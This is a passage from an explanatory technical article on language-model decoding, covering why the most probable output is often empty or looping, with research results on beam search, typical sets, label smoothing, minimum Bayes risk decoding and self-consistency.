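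Perplexity can also mislead for a general reason. A generator's log-perplexity is the average of −log R(x) over its samples, divided by the length, where R(x) is the probability that the scoring model gives to a text x. An average can't be lower than its smallest term, so a generator gets the best possible score by always printing the scoring model's most probable text of the required length, whatever that text is.

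Franca and Tong had four language models judge pairs of samples by quality. One of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra, ranked Periodic-400 last of all the generators. The other three each put a different untrained generator last, though two of them agreed with Nemotron in placing all four untrained generators below every trained model. Human raters compared only real text and the output of trained models, so they did not judge Periodic-400, though its output is obviously nonsense.

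### Reasoning models still loop

Looping became less severe as models grew and developers trained them on better examples of instructions and answers. It has returned in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. They drew 20 responses to every problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, each response capped at about 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

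| Model | Looping responses at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

The number before the "B" in a model's name is its parameter count in billions. All nine models looped at temperature 0, and within each family the smaller models looped more. The definition of a loop is, if anything, strict. Counting any run of 10 tokens that occurred 10 times raised the figure for QwQ-32B to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases the researchers inspected were harmless, such as a formula the solution needed several times.

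OpenThinker3 is a distilled model, trained to imitate the output of a larger "teacher", QwQ-32B. A perfect imitator would loop as rarely as its teacher, but the student looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in 4%. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops. They also found that OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of those to easy ones, which also supports this conclusion.

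Unlike the other models, the two Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeating that they would now present it in plain text. They reach an answer more often on easy problems, so they have more chances to get stuck this way.

Pipis and colleagues propose two mechanisms by which errors in learning turn into loops, one of which they call risk aversion. Suppose that the teacher usually takes the correct next step in a proof but sometimes restates a known fact. Restating a fact is easy to imitate, while the correct step differs from problem to problem. If the teacher restates the fact with probability p and otherwise makes progress, and the student cannot tell which of n possible steps is correct, maximum-likelihood training gives each step a probability of (1 − p)/n and the restatement p. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher's most probable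 choice is the correct step, at 0.7, but the student gives each possible step only 0.14 and the restatement 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the student therefore restates the fact, returns to the same decision and restates it again.

They tested this on small networks that had to find a path through a star-shaped graph. A start node leads to a central node, which branches into five separate paths, one of which ends at the goal. The training data consisted of walks that moved a step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice at the centre was hard to learn, because every later node has one way forward. Under greedy decoding, the network kept moving between the start and the centre and reached the goal in 5.48% of the tests, while picking a path at random would succeed in 20%. The loops disappeared when the paths were shorter and the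 right choice was easier to learn.

The other mechanism needs only small errors, provided that they persist. In a second set of walks, the walker picked one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the start if it had not found the goal. A perfect imitator would give every path a probability of 0.2. The trained network came close, but the path that was slightly ahead on one visit to the centre was still ahead on the next visit about 80% of the time. Greedy decoding therefore kept trying the same wrong path and reached the goal in 44% of the tests. (These figures come from a revised version of the paper, which corrected a fault in how the networks had been trained.)

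Both patterns appear in the written reasoning of OpenThinker3-1.5B. On a problem about sorting pairs of letters into words, it repeatedly wrote that a word consists of two letters in alphabetical order. On a problem about divisibility by 22, it made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times. These are single examples of each pattern, and Pipis and colleagues say real models are too complex for them to separate the causes cleanly.

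The self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured makes a loop harder to leave once it has begun, and very little repetition in the training data is enough to produce this effect. Pipis and colleagues replaced one in every thousand training walks with a walk that went back and forth between the start and the centre forever. The network's probability of returning to the start climbed towards 1 as a loop went on. A perfect imitator would do the same, because most of the training walks that begin with five of these round trips are endless loops. An ordinary walk makes five in a row with a probability of (0.7 × 0.3)⁵, or about 1 in 2,400.

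### What a higher temperature repairs

Pipis and colleagues, citing the Hugging Face model pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, say most developers recommend running reasoning models at a temperature high enough to avoid loops. In the researchers' tests, loops largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher, even when they no longer looped.

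In the graph experiments, the benefit of a positive temperature depended on the size of the errors. With small but persistent errors, every positive temperature tested raised the success rate from 44% to about 99%, and at a temperature of 1 the network's walks were as short as a perfect imitator's. With the hard choice at the centre, a higher temperature made the network leave the loop but gave it no information about which path to take. Even when the training walks included some exploration of wrong paths, the network at a temperature of 1 averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect imitator, and reached the goal in about 72% of the tests.

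The letter-pair problem shows the same limit in a real model. Pipis and colleagues cut off the student's reasoning just before its final loop and drew 50 continuations each from the student and the teacher. They had GPT-5 check which continuations contained an insight that would help solve the problem. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-5 found such an insight in 1 of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's. At a temperature of 1, the student's count rose to 8, and the teacher's was 32.

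## How can the mode be bad when most samples are good?

A translation model can give its highest probability to an empty output yet almost never produce one when sampled. Researchers disagree about why. Some say the mode is a poor representative of a distribution spread over a huge number of outputs. Others blame a small amount of noise in the training data, flaws in training, or human language itself, in which good text is rarely very predictable. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they imply different results for a search that had to skip the empty output.

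### The most probable outcome is often untypical

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and is tossed 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is more probable on every toss. Its probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10²², so in practice it never occurs. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are more than 10²⁸ such sequences. Yoshida, who uses this example, puts the chance of getting between 50 and 70 heads at about 97%.

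In information theory, an outcome's information is −log₂ of its probability, measured in bits, so less probable outcomes carry more information. The sequence of 100 heads carries about 74 bits, while the average, called the entropy of the distribution, is 97 bits. In a long series of tosses, nearly all the probability belongs to sequences whose information per toss is close to the average. These sequences make up the typical set. The mode carries the least information of any outcome, so it often lies outside the typical set.

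Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, made a similar argument about translation. They trained Transformers to translate German, Sinhala and Nepali to and from English. On held-out sentences, they compared the lengths and the word and word-pair frequencies of human translations, plain samples and beam search outputs. The samples mostly resembled the human translations. The beam search outputs were usually shorter, and these frequencies matched the training data less well.

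They also drew 1,000 samples per sentence to see how widely the models spread their probability. The ranges below cover the language pairs.

| | Held-out sentences, all languages | Test sentences, German | Test sentences, Sinhala and Nepali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the probability that the samples covered | 16.4–57.8% | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Sentences where all 1,000 samples were different | 3.3–37.0% | 41.5–46.7% | 52.1–87.3% |
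| Sentences where the beam search output was among the samples | 54.3–92.2% | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |

The spread was widest for Sinhala and Nepali, where the models had little training data and the test sentences came from a different kind of text. Depending on the language pair, between 2.8% and 33.3% of the test sentences had an empty translation among their 1,000 samples, usually only one. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the most probable translations hold so little probability that the mode is "essentially arbitrary".

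Their results show that the mode is poor evidence about the rest of the distribution. A model with an empty mode may still produce translations of the right length on average. Every translation of a long sentence is improbable, including the good ones, so a low probability does not make an output bad. Beam search outputs were rare among the samples but scored better than them. On the English-German test, beam search scored 34.9 on METEOR, a measure of similarity to a human translation, while a single sample averaged 20.5. The samples had the right statistics, but many were mediocre translations. Using the human translation to pick the best of 30 samples raised the score to 35.7.

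An untypical mode can be acceptable. Yoshida imagines four-word sentences such as "Joe eats delicious toast", in which each position has one common word with a probability of 10% and 90 rare words with a probability of 1% each. About 66% of the sentences contain only rare words (0.9⁴), but the most probable sentence consists of the four common ones. That sentence would be dull in fiction but might suit a technical manual. Being untypical can explain why a mode is bland, but not why so many modes are empty.

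### A rare bad output can outscore every good one

Yoshida and colleagues argue that a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode if its training data contain a little noise of the wrong kind. Suppose that a fraction 1 − ε of the training examples are good and spread evenly over N different outputs, while the remaining fraction ε are bad and spread evenly over M outputs. A perfect imitator gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/M. The mode is good as long as

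(1 − ε)/N > ε/M

Multiplying both sides by NM gives M(1 − ε) > Nε, which rearranges to

ε < M/(M + N)

A short sentence might have 20 good translations. With 10 possible bad outputs, the threshold is 10/30, so the mode stays good until a third of the training data is bad. A scientific abstract could take far more forms. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts and still only 10 bad outputs, the threshold falls to about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. At a noise rate of one in a trillion, each bad output would be about 10¹⁷ times as probable as any good abstract, but sampling would produce a bad output only once in a trillion draws on average.

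Yoshida and colleagues call such outputs low-entropy distractors because they take few different forms. An empty translation and a copy of the input are extreme cases, since each can be written in only one way.

The same counting explains how an empty output can be the mode even if most outputs are long. Yoshida considers strings written in a two-letter alphabet, where all strings of the same length are equally probable. There are 2ᴸ strings of length L, so if the model gives that length a total probability of p_L, each string gets p_L/2ᴸ. The empty string is the mode if p_L is less than 2ᴸ times the empty string's probability for every length L above zero. Even if a length of 10 were 1,000 times as probable as a length of zero, the empty string would still be more probable than any single 10-letter string, because 1,024 strings share the probability of that length.

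If this explanation is right, empty modes should be more common when an input has many good outputs, and Yoshida and colleagues found several signs of this. As source sentences got longer, their Chinese-English model gave the empty translation a lower probability, but the mode was empty more often. The number of good translations presumably grows roughly exponentially with length, while the probability of the empty translation fell much more slowly. In the base model LLaMA-7B, most of the prompts with a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single answer. In its descendants Alpaca and Guanaco, prompts with empty modes were generally more open-ended.

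Real training data contain this kind of noise. Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings often used to train translation models, has 1.9 million German-English pairs. Yoshida found that about 0.39% of them pair a German text with an empty English one. That is about 1 in 256, or 1 in 2⁸, so at this rate the empty translation is the mode once a translator faces more than eight independent choices between two equally good options. Half of the German texts in these faulty pairs are no longer than 35 characters, so the rate is probably lower for long sentences. But much less noise is enough to make the empty translation the mode for a long sentence. If a translation of 500 characters involved one such choice every 25 characters, there would be about a million good versions, and the empty translation would be the mode unless it were rarer than about one in a million.

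Yoshida also cites a 2018 experiment in which Ott and colleagues deliberately added noise by replacing some target sentences in the training data with copies of the source. When 1% of the examples were copies, BLEU fell by 3.3 points with a beam of 20. At 10%, scores more than halved for every decoder they tested except greedy decoding. A perfect imitator trained with 1% copies would have a copy as its mode for any sentence with more than about 100 equally probable good translations.

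None of this proves that noisy data caused the bad modes in real models. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that the empty modes of their GPT-2 story model must come from a modelling error, because the stories are much cleaner than translation data. They suspect that training on stories did not completely overwrite what GPT-2 had learned about when a text ends. However, the threshold applies to a model's probabilities whatever their source, so a modelling error that gives the empty output a probability of one in ten thousand does as much damage to the mode as noisy data that does the same.

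### Noise that spoils samples and leaves the mode clean

Other kinds of noise make most samples bad but leave the mode good. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a large set of equally probable, well-written 100-word stories, in which someone then misspells each word with probability 1/10. A perfect imitator of these stories would make 10 spelling mistakes per sample on average, and only about 1 in 38,000 samples (0.9¹⁰⁰) would have none. But the mode contains no mistakes, because the correct spelling of each word has probability 0.9 and its misspellings share the other 0.1.

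Spelling mistakes take many forms, so no single misspelt story can be as probable as the correct one. Such varied noise therefore affects sampling more than a search for the mode, which is vulnerable to noise that takes few forms. Top-p sampling and low temperatures help prevent spelling mistakes by suppressing unlikely tokens. Dividing an output's log-probability by its length helps a search avoid short outputs, but not distractors of normal length.

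Yoshida imagines a program that predicts the next frame of a television broadcast with both kinds of noise. A damaged cable adds random specks to every frame, and one frame in 1,000 is lost and replaced by a black screen. Sampling from a perfect model usually gives a speckled picture and occasionally a black screen. If more than about 1,000 pictures are equally probable, a search for the most probable frame always returns the black screen. A search that excluded the black screen would return a clean picture, because the model has learned the difference between the picture and the specks.

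### Label smoothing and the end token

Some empty modes come from the way developers train translation models. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) removed every pair with an empty side from their training data. They then ran beam search with a beam size of 512 on 200 test sentences per language direction. Beam search is not exact, so the empty outputs they found may not be modes.

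One cause of empty translations was label smoothing. Shi and colleagues found that it acted mainly by making proper translations less probable, rather than by making the end token more probable at the first position. In the German-English model, it lowered the average log-probability of a token in the human translation from −0.40 to −0.51, which lowers the total for a 20-token translation from −8.0 to −10.2. The log-probability of the empty translation fell less, from −8.94 to −9.41, so label smoothing can make the empty translation more probable than the 20-token one.

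The other cause was the end token itself. No training sentence ended at the first position, yet the end token had a log-probability of −9.41 there, or about 1 in 12,000. That made it nearly 4,000 times as probable as the least probable token. A network calculates a token's score by combining its internal state at the current position with a list of numbers for that token, and the end token uses the same list at every position. Shi and colleagues argue that training the network to make the end token probable at the ends of sentences also makes it somewhat more probable where it never occurred. They tested this by giving each sentence length its own end token, so that a sentence of 20 tokens could only end with the token for length 20.

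| Training | German to English: empty outputs (relative length) | English to German: empty outputs (relative length) |
|---|---|---|
| One end token, no label smoothing | 43.0% (0.35) | 42.5% (0.36) |
| One end token, label smoothing | 52.5% (0.26) | 52.5% (0.31) |
| Separate end tokens, label smoothing | 2.5% (0.74) | 2.0% (0.86) |

Removing label smoothing did not fix most of the problem, though it had helped more in Yan and colleagues' exact searches. Separate end tokens eliminated nearly all the empty outputs, but the translations were still much shorter than the references.

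Shi and colleagues also trained models to translate between Chinese and Japanese, which produced few empty outputs (3% or less) even with a single end token. They suggest that this is because the length of a translation is easier to predict for this language pair. In the Japanese-Chinese data, the uncertainty about the target length, given the source length, was equivalent to a choice among 12 equally likely lengths, compared with 27 for English-German. When they removed the English-German pairs with the most unusual lengths, the uncertainty fell to the equivalent of 12.4 lengths, and the share of empty outputs fell from 42.5% to 20%. Stricter filtering reduced the uncertainty to 6.9 lengths and the share of empty outputs to 1%.

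Length uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation, because the Japanese-Chinese model had only 2% empty outputs while the English-German model had 20% at almost the same uncertainty. The filtering probably also removed truncated translations, since these tend to be unusually short. If so, the improvement supports the noise explanation as much as the end-token explanation.

Yoshida also questions whether a model trained on filtered data is wrong to give the empty translation some probability. In some Europarl pairs, the English side is cut off after the first word, "And", or after the number "(1)". Someone who had seen these would be unwise to risk 1,000 dollars to win one dollar by betting that the test set contained no empty translations. On this view, the model generalises sensibly from truncated translations to empty ones, and separate end tokens help because they make that generalisation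 harder.

Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, argues that no existing explanation is complete and points to the difficulty of generalising to contexts a model has never seen. Eikema doesn't rule out good modes but sees no reason to expect them.

The training faults and the noise explanation are compatible. Giving the empty translation a probability of 1 in 12,000 is a small error that someone sampling from the model would hardly notice. It makes the empty translation the mode only because so many good translations share the remaining probability that each gets even less.

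### Text with about the expected amount of information

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* that people expect text to carry about as much information as natural language does on average, that is, close to its entropy. On this account, text seems unnatural if it is so improbable that it is hard to process or so probable that it tells the reader little. Highly probable text would then be bad even if the model had learned from flawless data.

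They tested this with a GPT-2 model that wrote stories and a BART model that summarised news articles. For each story prompt or article, they estimated the model's entropy from 100 plain samples. They then generated text with greedy decoding, beam search and several sampling methods. Five people scored each generated or human-written text from 0 to 7, on fluency and naturalness for stories and on quality and accuracy for summaries.

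The information content of the human texts and the highest-rated generated texts clustered around the model's entropy, while the lowest-rated generated texts tended to carry much less information. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy had significantly higher average ratings than texts outside that range. Highly rated texts also fell inside the range significantly more often than plain samples did. The pattern remained when the researchers divided information by text length, so length alone did not explain it.

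The evidence mainly concerns text that is too probable. Nearly all decoding methods favour probable text, so fewer than 5% of the rated texts carried more information than the range allows. Meister and colleagues warn that the mathematics of typical sets does not strictly apply to language models. The standard definition requires a process whose statistics stay the same over time and can be estimated from one long enough run. A language model's predictions can depend on all the preceding text, and its output ends permanently at the end token.

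Even if the typical set did apply, its use in decoding would be unclear. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) asks why producing typical text should need a special decoding method if plain sampling already does it. One possible answer is that a model's typical text differs from human text. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, human writing had a much lower perplexity than plain samples, so it carried noticeably less information than the model's typical text. Meister and colleagues found a closer match between the two, perhaps because their GPT-2 model had further training on the same kind of stories.

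The amount of information also cannot be used to tell a surprising idea from a spelling mistake, as Yoshida points out, because both make a text less probable. In the misspelt-stories example, the typical text has about 10 mistakes, and a decoder set to match the expected amount of information would reproduce them.

### The most probable output of a fixed length

Yoshida and colleagues excluded the empty output by searching for the most probable output of a fixed length. This search should find another bad output if highly probable text is bad in itself, but a normal sentence if only a few bad outputs are more probable than the good ones.

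They used the Chinese-English translation model and the GPT-2 story model. For a Chinese headline about bombs in Thai tourist areas, the search found these translations:

| Required length in tokens | Most probable translation | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | (empty) | −7.91 |
| 4 | "Four people died" | −9.22 |
| 6 | "Four people were killed." | −9.77 |
| 8 | "In Thailand, four people died." | −10.37 |
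| 10 | "A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people." | −10.63 |
| 12 | "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." | −9.60 |

The empty translation was only about five times as probable as the 12-token one, which is a good translation of the headline. The 12-token translation was also more probable than those of 6, 8 and 10 tokens, so shorter translations were not always more probable. For a story about a girl who gets a telescope and watches the night sky, the story model's mode was empty, but its most probable seven-token ending was exactly the one the human author had written, "Sarah loved her new telescope."

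Yoshida and colleagues report that these outputs were nearly always fluent and relevant when the required length left room for a sentence. They found no degenerate outputs in a random sample of 30 from the story model. The translation model had a few failures, including a 10-token output that broke off after "when we" and a 12-token one with a number sign before and after an otherwise normal sentence. The researchers made these judgments themselves, without independent raters, but BLEURT, a learned quality score, also rose with the required length, from 27.7 at 6 tokens to 47.9 at 12.

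The results favour the distractor explanation over the view that modes are inherently bad. The 12-token mode is as atypical as any other mode and has less information than every other output of its length, yet it is usually a good sentence. Yoshida concludes that the low probability of the mode "can't be the whole story". But the test does not show where the distractors come from, because noisy data and a badly trained end token would both make an empty output the most probable, with good sentences ranked below it.

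The search also went only up to 12 tokens, because exact search is very slow when the length is fixed. Many real translations have 30 tokens or more. To reach realistic lengths, Yoshida and colleagues used a modified beam search. They trained a small classifier on the model's samples to estimate how likely a partial translation was to end at the required length, and added the logarithm of this estimate to the translation's log-probability when ranking candidates in the beam. For comparison, they ran an ordinary beam search forced to stop at that length.

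With a beam of 5 and the length of the human translation, search with the classifier found a more probable translation than ordinary search for 62.5% of the sentences and a less probable one for 26.4%. BLEURT rose from 59.9 to 63.9, and BLEU barely changed. More probable translations were therefore no worse at these lengths, and possibly better, but the search was no longer guaranteed to find the mode.

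Fixing the length removes only distractors of the wrong length. Even if a model copies its input with a probability of only one in a billion, for a long enough input the copy would be more probable than any good translation of about the same length. This may also be why Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues saw a likelihood trap in GPT-2's continuations even though the length was probably fixed at 30 tokens. Their example of a very probable continuation repeated a sentence from the prompt, and there are far fewer ways to repeat a prompt than to continue it well.

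LLaMA-7B often copied its prompt, so for this model Yoshida and colleagues replaced the length classifier with one that predicted whether an answer would be good. They trained it on scores from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would like. On 248 instructions, human raters chose the guided answer 55.0% of the time and the ordinary beam search answer 30.5% of the time, and the rest were ties. Even where ordinary beam search produced some text, the reward model scored the guided answer higher in 59.9% of cases and lower in 19%, so the gain did not come only from avoiding empty answers. But a reward model measures general quality as well as degeneracy, so part of the improvement may come from choosing better answers among the normal ones.

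## When is the most probable text also the right text?

Most editors would correct "He have two dogs" to "He has two dogs", and there are few other good corrections. If empty translations are the most probable output because so many good translations split the remaining probability, then the most probable output of a network that corrects grammar should be much better than that of a network that translates, even if both have the same design.

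Stahlberg and colleagues tested this in their 2022 study of uncertainty and the mode. They trained five copies of the same 121-million-parameter Transformer, four to translate (from English into German, and from German, Finnish and Lithuanian into English) and one to correct grammar. None used label smoothing, a known cause of empty outputs.

### Measuring how many answers are right

Intrinsic uncertainty is the degree to which one input allows many different correct outputs. To measure it, Stahlberg and colleagues took test sentences for which several people had each written an answer, and calculated

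u = (average edit distance between two of the answers) / (average length of the answers)

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The slides for Stahlberg's talk *Tackling Intrinsic Uncertainty with SCONES* (2022) include two correct translations of a German sentence, "The pixel will receive updates until October 2026" and "The pixel phone gets updates till 10/2026". They are 5 word edits apart and average 7.5 words in length, so u is 5/7.5, or about 0.67. Two editors correcting the same faulty sentence might write "He has lived here for ten years" and "He has been living here for ten years". These are 2 edits apart, so u is about 0.27.

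In the real test sets, u was higher for translation than for grammar correction at every sentence length, and it rose with length in both tasks. The translation values are rougher because each sentence had only two human translations, while the two grammar correction sets had ten and four corrections per sentence.

### The same network on two tasks

| | Translation | Grammar correction |
|---|---|---|
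| Quality as the beam widens | Peaks at a beam of 4, then drops sharply | Levels off after a beam of 10 |
| Search errors | Over 20% of sentences in every language pair, even with a beam of 500 | None with a beam above 10 |
| Sentences where exact search needed at most 1,000 steps | About 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Spread of probability | The top 1,000 outputs hold half the probability for only a tiny fraction of sentences | The single best output holds about 40% on average |

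The last row explains the others. If the best correction has a probability of 0.4, an empty output would need a probability above 0.4 to displace it, and training errors don't give it nearly that much. The search is also easy, because few other outputs are probable enough to need checking. Grammar correction therefore doesn't depend on search errors to keep the decoder from returning a bad mode.

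Within each task, too, sentences with a higher u led to more search errors and a longer exact search than other sentences of similar length. The correlation between u and the number of greedy search errors was weak (0.18 to 0.24). Its correlation with the total probability of the 100 best outputs was stronger for translation (−0.53) and one of the two grammar sets (−0.51), but only −0.23 for the other grammar set.

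Translation and grammar correction differ in more than the number of correct answers. A corrected sentence keeps most of the original words and has nearly the same length, and Shi and colleagues found that translation models produce fewer empty outputs when the length is easy to predict. Copying the input, which ruins a translation, is also almost right in grammar correction. So the comparison shows that the architecture isn't the cause of the difference, but not how much of the difference comes from uncertainty alone.

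### Spelling one word

*Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) applies exact search to a task with even fewer acceptable outputs. The network receives the dictionary form of a word and a grammatical description, and has to spell the inflected form. Given the German *Bruder* (brother) and "genitive plural", for example, it should produce *Brüder*. Only one spelling is right, apart from rare pairs like "dreamed" and "dreamt".

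Across 90 languages, the Transformer's most probable output was never the empty string. Greedy decoding failed to find the most probable output for only 0.68% of the words, and its accuracy was 90.34%, compared with 90.37% for exact search. About a tenth of the most probable outputs were still wrong, so a task with one right answer protects against empty outputs but not against ordinary mistakes.

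The empty string was more probable here than in the translation models. Its average log-probability was −6.56, or about 1 in 700, compared with typically around 1 in 10,000 in translation. It was never the most probable output because the best inflection had an average log-probability of −0.617, a probability of about 0.54. This fits the counting argument about empty translations.

Even when a task has a single right answer, the most probable output can be wrong if the model has not learned the task. Forster and colleagues also tested a neural version of the hidden Markov model, an older design. Its most probable output was empty for 8.65% of words in languages with fewer than 1,000 training examples, and for 0.0002% in languages with at least 10,000. For Zarma, a language with 56 training examples, the figure was 81.25%. Forster and colleagues therefore leave open whether translation models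 suffer from ambiguity or from too little data. The results of Stahlberg and colleagues are some evidence against a shortage of data, because English to German suffered most from wide beams despite having the largest training set, 33 million sentence pairs.

### Letting several words be right at once

The softmax makes correct words compete, since the probabilities at each position have to add up to 1. Stahlberg and Kumar removed this competition in SCONES, a training method that gives every token a separate score between 0 and 1 for whether it can continue a valid translation. At one position in a sentence about the height of the stratosphere, "about" scored 0.987, "approx" 0.627 and "around" 0.389, for a total of 2.0 instead of the softmax's limit of 1.

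With a suitable setting, the highest-scoring translations under SCONES were adequate, and the empty translation scored well below them. Stahlberg and Kumar also created a synthetic version of English in which they could adjust the number of ways to translate a German sentence. SCONES performed better than the softmax under the added uncertainty. This is more direct evidence that splitting probability among correct outputs causes the problem, because they changed the uncertainty and kept the task the same. However, SCONES scores don't form a probability distribution, so the "most probable" translation is not a mode in the usual sense.

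### Greedy decoding and sampling in language models

Most comparisons on language models use greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, instead of an exact search for the most probable whole text. They therefore test whether favouring probable tokens helps, but not whether the most probable text is good.

Greedy decoding and sampling often perform similarly on tasks with a definite answer. *Improving Open-Ended Text Generation via Adaptive Decoding* (2024) compared them on Llama 2 chat models, using 300 problems each from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and MultiArith, an easier set.

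| Correct answers | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, greedy | 29.3% | 39.3% | 56.3% |
| GSM8K, top-p | 29.0% | 37.0% | 56.0% |
| MultiArith, greedy | 69.3% | 66.7% | 84.7% |
| MultiArith, top-p | 68.3% | 73.3% | 85.3% |

Only one gap exceeds 2.5 points, and it favours sampling. More recent tests give similar results. *The End of Manual Decoding* (2025) proposes a model that chooses its own sampling settings. On mathematics with Llama-Nemotron-8B, this model beat both greedy decoding and default sampling by about 3.5 points, so those two methods scored nearly the same. Default sampling also did not beat greedy decoding on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, or on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. In programming, *EVALOOOP* (2025) found no measurable benefit from sampling across 13 models, and suggests that the strict rules of code often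 make the most probable token the best one.

Settings can change whether greedy decoding or sampling scores higher. An earlier study concluded that greedy decoding and other deterministic methods beat sampling on most tasks. *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (2024) repeated part of that study with Llama-2-7B and reported a much lower score for greedy decoding than the earlier study had. With well-chosen settings, every sampling method tested could beat greedy decoding on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

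Reasoning models are a clearer exception, because their greedy output often loops. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, ran greedy decoding on two sets of mathematics problems with two 1.5-billion-parameter models. Between 26% and 32% of the solutions hit the length limit without finishing, and most of these were repeating a fixed phrase. Writing out the reasoning for a mathematics problem is open-ended even when the problem has a single right answer, because the solution can take many forms.

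*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes greedy decoding as satisfactory in translation and summarisation but sometimes awkward and repetitive in open-ended text such as stories and dialogue. The repetition matches the loops that Holtzman and colleagues counted in GPT-2's continuations.

### Choosing the output most like the others

If good outputs rank below a bad one because probability is split among them, a decoder could combine their shares. Minimum Bayes risk decoding does this by favoring outputs that resemble other probable outputs.

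Aboulalaâ points out that choosing the mode is already a decision rule with its own loss function. The loss is 0 if the output is exactly the right one and 1 otherwise, so the expected loss of an output y is 1 − P(y | x), which is smallest at the mode. By this standard, a translation with one misplaced comma is as bad as an empty page. Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses a graded measure of difference, d, instead. As *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) defines it for language models, the best response is the one with the smallest expected difference from a response drawn from the model:

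best y = the y that minimises Σ P(y′ | x) × d(y, y′), summed over all outputs y′

No decoder can compute the whole sum, so in practice it works from samples:

1. Draw a set of outputs from the model.
2. Compare each output with all the others, using a similarity measure such as BLEU.
3. Return the output with the highest average similarity.

Suppose a model gives the empty translation a probability of 0.10 and each of 30 good translations 0.03. Suppose also that any two different good translations have a similarity of 0.6, the empty translation has a similarity of 0 to every good one, and every translation has a similarity of 1 to itself. The empty translation's expected similarity to a translation sampled from the model is then 0.10. For a good translation, it is 0.03 × 1 + 0.87 × 0.6, or about 0.55. Each good translation scores much higher than the empty one, although the empty one is more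 than three times as probable. With these similarities, the empty translation would need a probability of nearly 40% to score highest.

Eikema and Aziz, who argued that the mode of a translation model is arbitrary, report that an approximate version gave competitive results. However, the method can only return a text that is in the sample. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* avoids this limit when the answers have a structure that lets a program calculate the best response directly. For example, if the answers are numbers and the loss is the squared error, the best response is their average, which may not be among the samples.

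### A wrong string and a right answer

Self-consistency is a simpler way of pooling. The decoder samples many worked solutions to a problem, discards the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. This is minimum Bayes risk decoding where the similarity between two solutions is 1 if they reach the same answer and 0 otherwise.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), who proposed it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, illustrate it with a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the remaining nine for 2 dollars each, so she earns 18 dollars. Someone who forgets the baking gets 26. Suppose a model gives the possible solutions these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

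| Final answer | Written solutions | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10 solutions at 0.05 each | 0.50 |
| 26 | One at 0.12 and one at 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 30 other answers | One solution each, at 0.01 | 0.30 |

The most probable string is a solution that ends in the wrong answer, 26, so exact search returns that answer. The correct answer, 18, is the most probable one when the probabilities of all solutions that reach the same answer are added together. A single sample is right half the time. Among 40 samples, about 20 will end in 18 and about 8 in 26, so the most common answer is nearly always right.

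The total in the last column is what Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, call the answer marginal. For an answer a and reasoning z, it is

m(a | x) = Σ P(z, a | x), summed over all possible reasoning z

With enough samples, self-consistency returns the answer with the largest m. This is still a mode, but of the answers rather than the strings.

Wang and colleagues tested it on several models, drawing 40 solutions per problem. These are the results for PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters:

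| Benchmark | Greedy decoding | Majority vote | Vote weighted by the probability of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% | 59.9% |
| MultiArith | 94.7% | 99.3% | 92.2% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 79.0% | 86.6% | 76.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.0% | 80.7% | 76.2% |

The gain was smaller for the weakest model, UL2-20B, which went from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K.

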